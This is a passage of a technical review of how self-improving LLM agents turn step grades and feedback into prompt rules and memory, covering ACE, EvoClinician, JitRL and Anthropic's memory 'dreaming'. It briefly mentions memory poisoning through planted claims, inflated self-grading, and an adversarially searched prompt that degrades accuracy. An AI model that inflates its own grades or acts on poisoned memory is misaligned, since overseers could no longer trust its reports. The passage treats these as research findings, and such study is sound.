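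ACE stores its lessons as separate items in a "playbook". Each item has an identifier, a short text, and two counters that record how often it seemed to help or harm. One model, the Reflector, reads the transcript and any available feedback, such as whether the code ran or what the correct answer was. Another model, the Curator, proposes new items, and ordinary software adds them to the playbook and merges near-duplicates. Otherwise, only the counters on existing items change.

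ACE therefore gives detailed feedback on rules, while EvoClinician's grader gives it on actions. In the lamp case, a grader like EvoClinician's would grade the order lookup, and ACE would assess whether the rule that recommended it had helped.

On AppWorld, ACE raised the average of four success measures from 42.4 to 59.4, compared with 46.4 for GEPA. It reached 57.2 without access to correct answers, because the results of running the code provided enough feedback. In a separate test, the full method gained 17.0 points over the original agent, while a variant without itemised updates gained only 3.6, which supports the case for small edits.

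The method depends on feedback of this quality. When ACE learned continuously on a financial labelling task without access to the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Missing answers do not always prevent learning, however, since accuracy on a financial calculation task rose from 67.5% to 78.5% without them.

### When a popular rule does harm

In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (October 2026), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues repeated ACE's procedure with eleven combinations of model, benchmark and feedback. The first playbook from each combination helped in five cases, made little difference in two and did harm in four. The order of the training tasks could change the result. One model succeeded on 78.4% of AppWorld tasks without a playbook, and on 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0% with playbooks that ACE had written from the same training tasks in three different orders.

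ACE's counters did not show the harm. One rule was to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument" when finishing a task, but many AppWorld tasks require no answer. With rules like this in the prompt, the agent gave an answer in 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. Every task ends with the same command, so the rule came up constantly. The Reflector marked it helpful 123 times and never marked it harmful.

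EvoClinician's method of removing the least cited rules would probably have kept this one. Pham and colleagues tried something similar with ACE's counters. They cut playbooks to 40% of their length, keeping the items with the best tags. In three of the four cases where the original playbook did harm, the shorter one did too.

The Reflector never wrote this rule when it received more detailed feedback, showing which tests had failed and not just whether the whole task had passed. But two of the three playbooks with results of 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0% were harmful even with this feedback, so detail alone does not make an updater reliable.

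### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

The rule about answers was too broad because it applied to tasks that needed no answer. Such a rule may work in the cases that produced it but fail in cases that look similar, so test cases should include some just outside the rule's intended scope. For a rule about broken lamps, these might be a working lamp with a loose bulb and a lamp the customer dropped.

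An updater can also make the opposite mistake by saving a list of examples without finding what they have in common. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hidden rules. In one task, an agent had to count flights, excluding those of airlines in "review queue B8". It knew that Lufthansa was in the queue, and feedback revealed that Thai Airways was too and ITA Airways was not. The hidden group was the founding members of Star Alliance, so the agent should also have excluded United Airlines.

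With GPT-6-Luna, the weaker of two models, ACE excluded airlines and other items 92.5% of the time when feedback had named them, but only 12.2% of the time when they were unseen members of the same groups. It still passed 95% of the practice levels because a list of exceptions was enough for those, so an operator who checked only familiar cases would have concluded that it was learning well. The sign of this failure is a rule list that keeps gaining specific names while results on new names don't improve.

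The stronger GPT-6-Sol often found the group. With it, ACE solved about 60% of the test inputs that required the general rule, compared with 8% with the weaker model. But a stronger model can also produce rules that are too broad. With GPT-6-Sol, GEPA's rules wrongly excluded about a third of the items that did not belong to the groups.

Qiu and colleagues also raised the weaker model's overall accuracy from 52.5% to 71.5% by telling ACE's updater that each label stood for a well-known group. A shop could similarly tell its updater which categories its policies use, such as product type, price and days since purchase.

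### Long prompts and conflicting rules

Rule lists grow because each new case can justify adding a rule, and an unnecessary rule rarely causes an obvious failure. In one experiment, Pham and colleagues used a version of ACE that merged similar lessons but never deleted any, and let it go through the training tasks up to ten times. In one AppWorld setting, the agent then succeeded 46.6% of the time with the resulting playbooks and 78.4% of the time without any playbook.

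GEPA's prompts can grow too. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to improve the instructions of a model that reviews tool calls. The instructions grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens, while the two reported accuracy figures rose from 91.0% to 92.5% and from 87.6% to 90.4%. These gains may justify the longer prompt, but the operator pays for the extra tokens on every call.

True and seemingly harmless sentences in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal so that it searched for a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. The prompt it found contained trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, alongside the normal formatting instruction. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

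A budget limits the length of the list, but the updater still has to choose what to remove. *When Rules Learn* (2026) found that its legal search agents did not improve mainly by writing better rules over time, so it stresses removing ineffective ones.

Longer lists are also more likely to contain contradictions. The shop might have one rule to confirm the customer's address before a refund and another never to ask for information already in the order record. The agent may follow either rule, depending on their order or wording. Likely signs of a contradiction are inconsistent behaviour in similar cases and a rule with many marks for both help and harm. An updater should compare each new rule with the base instruction as well as the rule list, since the imaging rule from case 731 conflicted with the base instruction.

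### Lessons from one lucky case

An updater that writes rules after every task will sometimes base them on chance results. One safeguard is to activate a rule only after several tasks support it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares learning methods, including one that does this and one that takes rules from single tasks.

Waiting for more evidence works best when lucky successes are rare. Suppose 70% of customers who report a broken lamp have a valid claim. An agent that refunds everyone without checking has a 34% chance (0.7³) of being right three times in a row, and the updater could then easily conclude that checks are unnecessary. To find out whether a rule helps, the operator has to compare similar tasks with and without it.

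Pham and colleagues do this with groups of related rules. They divide a playbook into eight blocks and, on each practice task, include each block with a probability of one half. The estimated effect of a block is

effect = average success with the block − average success without it

The other blocks vary at random, so on average they do not favour the runs with the block or the runs without it, and every run provides evidence about all eight blocks. The estimate's variance is about 4σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of success on a task and n is the number of runs. If about 80% of runs succeed, σ² is 0.16, and 400 runs give a 95% margin of about 8 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 6 points takes about 680 runs. The method tests rules in blocks because a single rule usually has an effect smaller than 6 points.

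The full method writes three playbooks, removes the blocks that seem to do harm, and tests the shortened playbooks against the full ones and against no playbook. Across ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, it raised average success to 66.9%, compared with 55.5% for the full playbooks and 54.1% for no playbook. Most of that gain came from testing several playbooks before using one, since choosing the best option from the full playbooks and no playbook, without removing any blocks, reached 66.4%. Removing blocks helped more when playbooks had grown for a long time, adding 3.1 points on average. The approach needs practice tasks that have a measurable outcome and resemble the tasks the agent will face.

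## Turning grades into memory that steers later actions

Memory suits lessons that are too specific for the prompt, because the agent reads an entry only in cases like the one that produced it. But if the agent's search returns the wrong entries, it reads advice meant for a different problem.

### What an entry contains

EvoClinician's memory entries have five parts:

m = (φ(hₜ), aₜ, oₜ₊₁, gₜ, rₜ)

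Here φ(hₜ) is a short summary of what the agent knew before the action, aₜ is the action, oₜ₊₁ is the result, gₜ is the step grade and rₜ is the grader's reason. The Evolver writes entries only for actions with strong feedback, such as HIGH_YIELD or CRITICAL_ERROR. A shop's entry for a premature refund might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | Customer reports a broken lamp and has given the order number. The agent has not opened the order. |
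| Action | Issues a full refund |
| Result | The payment goes through |
| Grade | CRITICAL_ERROR |
| Reason | The agent did not check the purchase date. The order was 14 months old, and the policy allows 30 days. |

He and colleagues instruct the Evolver to base the summary only on the dialogue up to the turn where the action occurs. If the situation in this entry mentioned that the purchase was 14 months old, the search would mostly return the entry to agents that had already looked up the order and no longer needed the warning.

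### Finding and deleting entries

At each turn, EvoClinician searches for entries whose situations resemble the current one. He et al. suggest building the query from a summary of the case and the latest result. An embedding model turns the query and each stored situation into lists of numbers, and the search returns the k entries whose lists are most similar to the query's. The agent treats the retrieved entries as suggestions or warnings and is prompted to check that they match the current case.

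A useful memory entry can't help the agent if the search misses it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a benchmark called Continual-ARC. The framework selected only six entries, before it saw the task. The agent returned to a familiar puzzle 154 times with the right rule in memory, but received that rule only 40 times.

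When the memory is full, EvoClinician deletes the entries with the lowest keep score:

keep score = α × log(1 + times retrieved) − β × age

Age is the number of cases since the entry was created, and α and β are constants the designer sets in advance. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, the score of an entry that searches have returned five times starts at log 6, or 1.79, and falls by 0.01 with each case, reaching zero after 179 cases. Fifty retrievals would extend this only to 393 cases, because the logarithm grows slowly.

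An entry's score starts at zero and falls while no search returns it, so the entry can lose its place to an older, popular one before a similar customer appears.

Like EvoClinician's citation count for prompt rules, the formula measures how often an entry is retrieved rather than how much it helps. It also ignores the grade, so a misleading entry about a common situation can outlast a warning about a rare but serious mistake. A shop could exempt safety warnings from automatic deletion and replace the retrieval count with a measure of usefulness.

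### Why failures stay in memory

An agent that remembers only successes cannot tell how often an action fails. Suppose immediate refunds are right in 7 of 10 cases, and refunds after an order lookup are right in 9 of 10. A memory without failures holds seven examples of immediate refunds and nine of refunds after a lookup, so both actions seem to work every time.

Recording failures can also keep an agent from repeating them. When He et al. removed CRITICAL_ERROR entries from EvoClinician's memory, its average diagnostic score fell from 59.8 to 57.8 out of 100, and the average cost per case rose from 1,275 to 1,335 units. Removing the other negative entries instead lowered the score to 58.9 and raised the cost to 1,300 units. These differences are modest, but both score and cost changed in the expected direction.

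A failure entry is less complete than a success entry because it records what to avoid but not what to do instead. Including the reason for the grade can fill that gap. For example, "The agent did not check the purchase date" identifies the missing step, while CRITICAL_ERROR alone might lead the agent to stop giving refunds.

### Using stored scores to change the agent's choice

EvoClinician adds memory entries to the text given to the model and leaves their use up to the model. JitRL (Li et al., ICML 2026) converts memory entries into numbers that directly change the probability of each action.

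After a run, an evaluator scores every action, using a scale from −3 to +3 for web tasks. JitRL then adds up the scores from each action onwards, giving later ones less weight. If rₜ is the score of action t, its discounted return is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an order lookup, a policy check and a refund score +1, 0 and +3. With γ = 0.5, the lookup's return is 1 + 0 + 0.75 = 1.75, so it gets some credit for the refund that followed. With γ = 0.1, the return is only 1.03. Li and colleagues used 0.5 for text games and 0.1 for websites, so on websites an action's return is almost the same as the evaluator's score for that action alone.

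Memory stores each action with its situation and its return. Raw web pages contain too much irrelevant detail to compare directly, so JitRL replaces names and ID numbers in web addresses with placeholders. The pages for customer 123 and customer 456 then count as the same type. When JitRL searches within a type, it compares details such as filters and typed text by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of words two descriptions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. If two descriptions contain five distinct words in total and share four of them, their similarity is 0.8.

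The search retrieves up to ten of the nearest stored situations. The estimate of V is the average of all their returns, and the estimate of Q for an action is the average of the returns that followed that action. As before, the advantage is Q − V.

The model also gives each possible action a score, z, known as a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z)

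JitRL adds a multiple of the advantage to each score before this conversion:

z′ = z + βA

Here β sets how strongly memory affects the choice. Suppose the search finds five earlier cases in which a customer had reported a broken lamp and given the order number. Three immediate refunds had returns of 1, 0 and 2, and two order lookups had returns of 4 and 3. The average of all five is V = 2. With β = 0.2, the update is:

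| Action | Q | Advantage | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Look up the order | 3.5 | +1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The model initially chose the refund more often than the lookup, but it now chooses the lookup more often. It still chooses the refund 43% of the time, so one batch of earlier cases is not enough to make it choose the lookup reliably.

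JitRL gets these scores without access to the model's internals. The agent proposes three actions, numbers them and picks a number, and JitRL uses the log-probability of each number as the score for that action. If the model's provider hides those probabilities, the agent states a confidence from 0 to 100 for each action, and JitRL converts it into a score. JitRL also adds actions from memory that the model did not propose, each with a score of zero.

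When an action doesn't appear in the retrieved cases, JitRL assigns it Q = V + α/n with a set probability and Q = 0 otherwise. Here n is the number of retrieved cases, and α is a constant that Li and colleagues set to 5. In the lamp example, an untried action such as asking for a photograph would have an advantage of +1 with the α/n bonus and −2 without it. JitRL applied the bonus 65% of the time in text games but only 5% of the time on websites. If a shop raised this rate, its agent would try untested actions on customers more often.

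### Where the update comes from

The formula z′ = z + βA is the exact solution to an optimisation problem. Let π(a) be the probability that the model originally gives to action a, and π′(a) the probability after the update. The aim is to find the π′ that maximises

Σ π′(a)A(a) − (1/β) × Σ π′(a) log(π′(a) / π(a))

The first sum is the average advantage of the chosen action. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The problem rewards better actions but penalises large departures from the original model. A larger β weakens the penalty.

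The new probabilities must add up to 1. The standard way to enforce this is to add a term ν(Σ π′(a) − 1), where ν (nu) is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each π′(a) to zero:

A(a) − (1/β)(log π′(a) − log π(a) + 1) + ν = 0

Rearranging gives

log π′(a) = log π(a) + βA(a) + (βν − 1)

The last term is the same for every action, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The original score z(a) differs from log π(a) by an amount that is also the same for every action. Adding βA(a) to each score therefore produces the best π′.

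For the same reason, V has no direct effect on the result. Subtracting the same V from every Q doesn't change the gaps between the scores, and softmax depends only on those gaps. In the lamp example, adding βQ instead of βA would give scores of 1.1 and 1.4 but the same probabilities. V matters only because it helps set the value of untried actions and because of a further step in the implementation.

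In that step, Li and colleagues divide every advantage by the largest absolute value among them. The advantages of −1 and +1.5 become −0.67 and +1, and the probability of a lookup rises to 0.53 rather than 0.57. This keeps the numbers stable across tasks with different scoring scales, but it discards how large the advantages originally were. Advantages of −0.01 and +0.015 would have the same effect, so a trivial difference between two actions can change the agent's behavior as much as a large one.

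Li and colleagues also prove that the estimates approach the true values as memory grows. The proof assumes that searches find ever closer matches, that the agent keeps trying each action, that its behaviour changes more and more slowly, and that errors in the returns average out to zero. The last assumption excludes a grader with a consistent bias. If the grader always overrates polite delays, their estimated value will stay too high no matter how many entries are added to memory.

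### What JitRL achieved

Li and colleagues tested JitRL on WebArena, a set of working websites that includes a shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum and a map. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash tried each task five times. On the fifth attempt, JitRL succeeded 51.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% for an agent that never changed and 43.0% for one that kept full transcripts of earlier attempts in its prompt. JitRL often had to correct a reasonable guess by the model. For example, when asked to find customer reviews, the model preferred the "Catalog" menu, but earlier runs had found them under "Marketing". JitRL used its memory of those runs to raise the score for "Marketing" from 0.7 to 1.4 and cut the score for "Catalog" from 0.9 to 0.4.

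In another test, the agent could draw only on memories from other tasks, which is closer to what a shop would face. JitRL still beat the unchanged agent on all five sites, but the gains varied widely. Success rose from 36.4% to 55.0% on the forum and from 23.4% to 37.0% on the shopping site, but only from 37.3% to 38.7% on a site for managing code.

In the text game Zork I, JitRL averaged 53.0 points over 50 games, compared with 46.8 for EvoTest and 8.5 for the unchanged agent. JitRL also learns from failures. At a cliff in Zork III, the model first proposed climbing down, which kills the player without a secured rope. With earlier deaths in memory, the score for climbing down fell from 0.9 to 0.3, while the score for tying the rope to a railing rose from 0.4 to 1.6.

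To test whether the score update itself mattered, Li and colleagues put the same retrieved entries in the prompt instead. Average success over the five attempts fell from 52.3% to 48.4% on the administration site and from 57.6% to 54.6% on the forum. They suggest that models fail to use some of the information in a long prompt. The graded entries in the prompt also did no better than Reflexion's ungraded written reflections, which reached 48.5% and 54.9% on the same two sites. How the agent used the entries may therefore have mattered at least as much as the grades in them.

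The experiments do not show how much of JitRL's gain comes from grading each action. Li and colleagues varied the form of the update, the number of retrieved cases, the description of the situation and the underlying model, but no version in the paper or its appendices replaced the step scores with a single score for the whole run.

JitRL is much cheaper than changing the model's weights. On WebArena, JitRL cost about $290, compared with $200 for the unchanged agent and $9,900 for WebRL, which trains a 70-billion-parameter model. But WebRL can do better when plenty of practice tasks are available. When both methods used the same 70-billion-parameter model, learned from the same practice tasks and then stopped learning, WebRL solved 46.1% of the test tasks and JitRL solved 40.9%.

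The search is fast. In one game, it took at most 22 milliseconds with fewer than 500 entries and 47 milliseconds with more than 2,000. Results were best when it returned between 8 and 14 cases. Fewer cases made the estimates unreliable, and more brought in cases that were too different.

JitRL can only strengthen actions the model has already proposed, so it cannot discover a method the model would never think of. Searching the memory also works poorly when the important features of a situation are hard to put into words, such as the positions on a chessboard. The memory entries come from real interactions, so a shop's memory may hold customers' private details.

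For a shop, putting old cases in the prompt also has an advantage that success rates don't measure, because the model can disregard a case that involved a different product. JitRL changes an action's score whenever its search finds a similar enough situation, whether or not the lesson applies.

### Advice for one stage of the work

Some systems store general advice instead of single events. EvoNote, from *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), writes health Community Notes, the short corrections that appear beneath misleading posts on the social network X. Each memory entry has a strategy, a trigger that describes when to use it, and the phase of work it belongs to (analysing the claim, gathering evidence or writing the note). For example, after mishandling a statistic, the agent might store advice to check the original source and the denominator, with similar numerical claims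 as the trigger and evidence gathering as the phase. EvoNote searches only the entries for the current phase and picks those whose triggers share the most words with the query.

EvoNote reaches this level of detail without grading individual steps. A judge reads the whole run, gives written feedback and rates the run as unsatisfactory, satisfactory or excellent. A second model turns the feedback and rating into advice about individual phases. It writes about failures to avoid if the run was unsatisfactory, things to improve if it was satisfactory, and successes to repeat if it was excellent. The second model therefore has to work out how much each action contributed to the outcome, as the updater in Reflexion does.

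On 1,200 posts, a model-based judge rated 81.2% of EvoNote's notes as helpful, compared with 73.2% when memory stopped growing after a warm-up period and 71.8% with no memory. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding to memory after the warm-up. The gain also depended on having seen a similar post. In a separate comparison with human-written notes, memory raised the share of cases EvoNote won by 5.1 percentage points when a post with similar correction logic had appeared in the previous 180 days, and by 4.3 points when the similar post was older. Memory made no difference in the 38 cases without a similar earlier post.

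### Grading the decisions about what to remember

An agent with a memory also has to decide what to write down, what to combine with an existing entry and what to skip. These decisions are actions too, but their value appears only later, when a search returns the entry and the agent uses it. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to grade them.

Their method gives the agent questions about earlier conversations, records which entries the search returns, and requires the agent to cite the ones it used. If the answer depends on a single passage in the conversation, the method also deletes the cited entry, repeats the search and has the agent answer again. The entry's grade depends on what happens:

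| Result | Grade |
|---|---|
| No search returns the entry | 0 |
| A search returns it and the answer is correct | 0.3 |
| The agent also cites it | 0.6 |
| The answer becomes wrong without it | 1.0 |
| The agent cites it in a wrong answer that becomes right without it | −1.0 |

The operations that wrote and revised the entry receive its grade. This test works poorly on ordinary questions because several passages often support the same answer. When the relevant passage was removed, the agent got only 5.2% of real questions wrong, compared with 98.7% of questions that the researchers had selected to depend on one passage.

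On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, 74.6% of the agent's memory entries never appeared in search results at any stage. Deleting those entries changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while deleting the 7.2% of entries that the agent cited lowered it by 12.4 points. This is a reason to measure which entries an agent uses before paying for more storage.

Jia and colleagues used these grades to train an 8-billion-parameter model to manage memory, so their method changes the model's weights, unlike JitRL and EvoClinician. With only the final score as feedback, the agent answered 63.4% of the test questions correctly. Grades based on retrieval and citation raised this to 70.2%, and adding the deletion test raised it to 77.5%. When Jia and colleagues shuffled the deletion test's results among the entries, accuracy was 70.5%, so the gain depended on crediting the right entries.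 The trained manager often merged facts about the same topic, which cut the number of entries from 412 to 198.

The grades can still be misleading. In 32% of the deletion tests, the answer stayed correct, mostly because memory held another copy of the same fact. Each copy then looks unnecessary on its own, but deleting both would lose the fact. The method avoids this by never deleting entries and by keeping the full conversation, so the experiment did not test how well an agent can forget. The trained manager also adapted poorly to new kinds of questions. Its accuracy fell to 58.4% on a second benchmark, and rose to 71.2% when the researchers changed what the memory was designed to store.

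An operator could apply the deletion test without training anything, by rerunning a set of test cases with and without a memory entry and using the difference in results instead of EvoClinician's retrieval count. The test would be especially useful for finding entries that cause wrong answers, which operators tend to keep when they rely on retrieval counts.

### Memory in deployed agents

Anthropic sells a similar kind of memory in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each memory has a path, like a file, and developers can read and edit it directly. The service also keeps every earlier version.

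Anthropic added a feature called dreaming in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes it as a separate job that reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and builds a new store while leaving the original intact. It can look for patterns across many sessions, whereas EvoClinician's Evolver updates memory after each case. Another feature has a separate grader check the agent's output against a developer's written criteria. The grader assesses the result rather than each action, so developers who want each action graded would have to add that themselves.

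On 6 November 2026, Anthropic published research titled *The components of agent memory*. A Chinese report on it, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, lists four layers of memory: session logs, notes, organised knowledge such as a wiki, and the material placed in the model's context. In a test of answering questions from a database, memory raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838, and that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. The stronger models turned failures into rules without being told how, by reflecting on each failure and testing the rule before saving it. Weaker models may need more guidance. Lorica reports that more explicit instructions about using memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641.

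Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian account of the research, also describes a comparison of what two models chose to save while playing the video game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters in 413 files and earned one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and earned four badges. Sonnet's notes soon went out of date, and it once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable saved plans and rules it had tested, which it could not read off the screen.

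Fable is also a much stronger model, so its notes can't explain the whole difference. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, adds that these were single games described by the company that makes both models. The principle is still useful for a shop. An agent can look up a customer's address whenever it needs it, so a stored copy adds little and may become wrong. But the agent can't look up that one brand ships its bulbs separately unless somebody has recorded it.

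Dreaming can also build the organised layer. In a test with about 350,000 company documents, IT之家 reports, the share of answers that met the standard rose from 13% to 48% as the number of dreaming sessions grew from 2 to 128. Combining the resulting wiki with a search tool raised the overall score from 54% to 61%. However, agents that write to the same memory can undo each other's work. In a contract task that Lorica describes, several agents edited one table at the same time, and the table ended up with 41 of the 57 facts it needed. A version with a separate page for each contract held all 57.

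### How one wrong grade spreads

A wrong grade affects one memory entry at first, but the agent may act on that entry many times. The effect depends on whether the grade was too low or too high.

If a grade is too low, the agent avoids the action and so gathers little evidence that could correct the mistake. Suppose the order system was down during a lookup, and the grader blamed the agent and gave the lookup −3. The only other similar case is an immediate refund with a return of +1. V is −1, so the advantages are −2 for the lookup and +2 for the refund. If the model originally scored both actions equally, JitRL's formula without the rescaling gives the lookup a probability of 31% when β = 0.2, so the agent will soon try it again. A larger β makes the agent respond more strongly to memory, which makes the error much harder to correct. With β = 1, the probability is 1.8%, and the next lookup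 will take about 56 similar cases on average.

If a grade is too high, the agent repeats the action, and each repetition can produce another wrong entry. Suppose the grader gives HIGH_YIELD to a refund that happened to be correct even though the agent skipped the order lookup. Searches return the entry ten times, the agent copies the action half the time, and the grader approves 30% of the copies. The first entry leads to 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 new wrong entries on average. Each of those can lead to 1.5 more, so the mistake spreads until the entries compete for the same places in the search results. If the grader approves only 10% of the copies, each entry leads to 0.5 new ones on average, and the whole chain averages two entries, including the first.

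These figures are invented, but they show why repeated praise from the same grader is weak evidence. A grader that mistook luck for good judgement once will probably do so again. Five similar entries then look like five independent confirmations, although the agent produced four of them by copying the first. EvoClinician's keep score would protect all five because searches repeatedly return them.

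In Anthropic's Pokémon research, one stored error caused repeated failures. Qubit describes how Claude had to cross a cave from the west side of a mountain to the east. A building where players heal their Pokémon stands near the western entrance, but Claude had recorded it as being on the east side. Each time Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the cave. It fell from the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town, and never reached the city beyond the cave.

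The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. Claude compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, then found and corrected the mistake. With the corrected note, it went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. The mistake was a wrong fact rather than a wrong grade, and there was only one game with each version of the notes, so the example doesn't show how often such errors spread. Nakayashiki's experiment with lessons from chance failures measured the first step of the process more systematically, and found that a single misleading lesson made fresh sessions more likely to choose the worse tool.

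Fu and colleagues, who developed EvoNote, also warn that an agent learning only from its own runs may reinforce its early misconceptions, and that people could post targeted claims to plant bad lessons in its memory. They recommend auditing, revising and deleting entries. Memory can also weaken an agent's safety habits even when every entry is accurate.

Claude could correct its note because the original log still existed. If a memory keeps only summaries and grades, there is no way to check them against what happened, so each entry should link to the run that produced it. It should also record which earlier entries the agent had read before it acted. An updater could then count five refund entries that stem from one lucky case as one piece of evidence. If the first grade later turns out to be wrong, the operator can find and recheck all the entries that followed from it.

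## Measuring whether step grades improved the agent

An agent that edits its prompt and memory after every task may not improve, and if it does, the step grades may not be the reason. The EvoClinician experiment provides evidence on both points.

### The EvoClinician experiment

He and colleagues tested the agent on Med-Inquire, the benchmark that supplied case 731. It contains 915 real cases from ten major medical journals. One language model plays the patient, and another returns examination and test results. The agent has a limited number of turns, and a judge model scores its diagnosis from 0 to 100. A score of 90 or more means the agent named the right disease. A score of 40 to 69 means its answer was partly correct, but the error would often change the treatment.

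Every agent met the cases in the same fixed order and could update itself only between cases. With gemini-3-pro as the underlying model, the averages were:

| Agent | Score | Turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static prompt | 48.2 | 9.8 | 1,380 |
| GEPA | 49.4 | 10.6 | 1,540 |
| Best agent with memory only | 52.0 | 10.0 | 1,435 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.6 | 9.7 | 1,360 |
| EvoTest | 57.9 | 9.4 | 1,605 |
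| EvoClinician | 59.8 | 9.1 | 1,275 |

The ranking by score was the same with the other three models. EvoClinician beat the static prompt by 11.6 points with gemini-3-pro, 10.6 with gpt-5.1, 10.1 with MedGemma-27b and 9.1 with gpt-4o-mini. The number of turns hardly varied, so the differences in cost came mainly from which tests the agents ordered.

Each case took 11.7 seconds with the static prompt, 17.1 seconds with EvoClinician, and 18.9 seconds with EvoTest. EvoClinician spent 6.1 of its 17.1 seconds on grading and updating. The cost column covers only the agent's questions and tests, not the computation for grading.

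### Whether the step grades caused the gain

He and colleagues also removed parts of EvoClinician one at a time, which researchers call an ablation.

| Version | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full EvoClinician | 59.8 | 1,275 |
| Grades for usefulness only | 58.6 | 1,510 |
| Updates to the prompt only | 56.7 | 1,315 |
| Updates to memory only | 55.3 | 1,390 |
| No grades for single actions | 54.6 | 1,405 |

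When the updater received feedback on the whole transcript instead of grades for single actions, the score fell by 5.2 points and the cost rose by 130 units. He et al. conclude that better credit assignment is the main benefit of their method.

EvoTest's result complicates that conclusion, because EvoTest has no step grades either, yet it scored 3.3 points more than EvoClinician did without them. The 5.2-point drop therefore measures how much EvoClinician depends on its own grades. Its updater relies on the grader to choose memory entries and remove rules, so both processes lose their input without the grades. EvoTest was built to learn from whole transcripts, and it can change more than the prompt and memory. To measure the value of step grades more generally, researchers would have to add them to EvoTest or redesign EvoClinician's updater to work without them.

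EvoTest scored 3.3 higher than the ablated EvoClinician but also spent 200 more units per case. Under the objective J = S − λC, it is the better of the two only if λ is below 3.3 / 200, or about 0.017.

The full EvoClinician scored 1.9 points higher than EvoTest at 21% lower cost. With the other three models, the score rose by 1.4 to 1.7 points and the cost fell by 20% to 21%. The lower cost is the clearer gain, but it depends on grading actions for efficiency as well as usefulness. Grades for usefulness alone raised the score from 54.6 to 58.6 but also raised the cost from 1,405 to 1,510. Adding grades for efficiency then cut the cost by 235 units. The updater's standard instructions already include reducing total cost, but they did not produce savings without step grades. A critique of the whole run that had to name wasteful tests might have lowered the cost too, but He and colleagues did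 not try one.

### A score that requires the answer

EvoClinician learns from a score based on the true diagnosis, which a clinic may learn months later or never. The simulated patient is also given the diagnosis, and any details it makes up have to fit it. Suppose the file describes a brain tumour but doesn't mention when the headaches occur. If the agent asks whether they are worse in the morning, the patient model may say yes because that is typical of a tumour. The agent then receives a clue derived from the diagnosis it is trying to find. Every agent in the comparison had this help, so it does not by itself explain EvoClinician's lead. But an agent that learns to ask such questions would improve in the simulator and might not improve with real patients. He and colleagues say that their scores do not establish clinical safety, and that noisy or biased grading could change the agent's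 behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

Other experiments on learning agents also rely on true outcomes. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tells the agent whether it completed each task correctly. *Hippo* (2026) gave official outcomes and reference answers to two earlier memory methods that originally used a model's judgement of success. Published gains may therefore come from better feedback than a deployed agent would get.

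### Learning from feedback that may be wrong

*HyperSkill* (2026) tested an agent that stores skills and judges its own success instead of receiving the true result. Judging itself lowered its success rate from 62.0% to 60.0% on one benchmark, from 51.2% to 47.3% on another and from 44.2% to 38.9% on GAIA, the test of general assistants. The agent kept 88% to 97% of its performance, but that includes tasks it could solve before it learned anything. If, hypothetically, it could solve 40% of the GAIA tasks without any stored skills, then learning from its own verdicts would have lowered its success rate slightly, from 40% to 38.9%.

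*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of an agent with and without graded memories. The agent, which translates questions into database queries, answered 52.4% correctly without memory, 54.0% with memories it had graded itself, and 56.9% when a separate check lowered inflated grades. None of these versions saw the right answers while learning. Self-graded memory improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and lowering the inflated grades increased that gain to 4.5 points.

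The effect of grading errors depends on their kind as well as their number. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) randomly reversed 10% or 20% of an agent's feedback while still scoring its answers correctly. Performance declined gradually, and at 10% the agent still did better than the strongest competing memory method. Random errors partly cancel out, unlike the repeated mistakes of a biased grader. Asadolahi and colleagues found that stronger judges, and judges from other model families, shared many of the original grader's errors. A useful check therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as the result of running the query. In the shop, payment records and reopened tickets could provide that evidence.

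An agent can also test a lesson before storing it. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), the agent makes up practice tasks, extracts lessons from its attempts, and tries each lesson again before keeping it. This last step removed unreliable lessons and raised the agent's success by 4.5 points.

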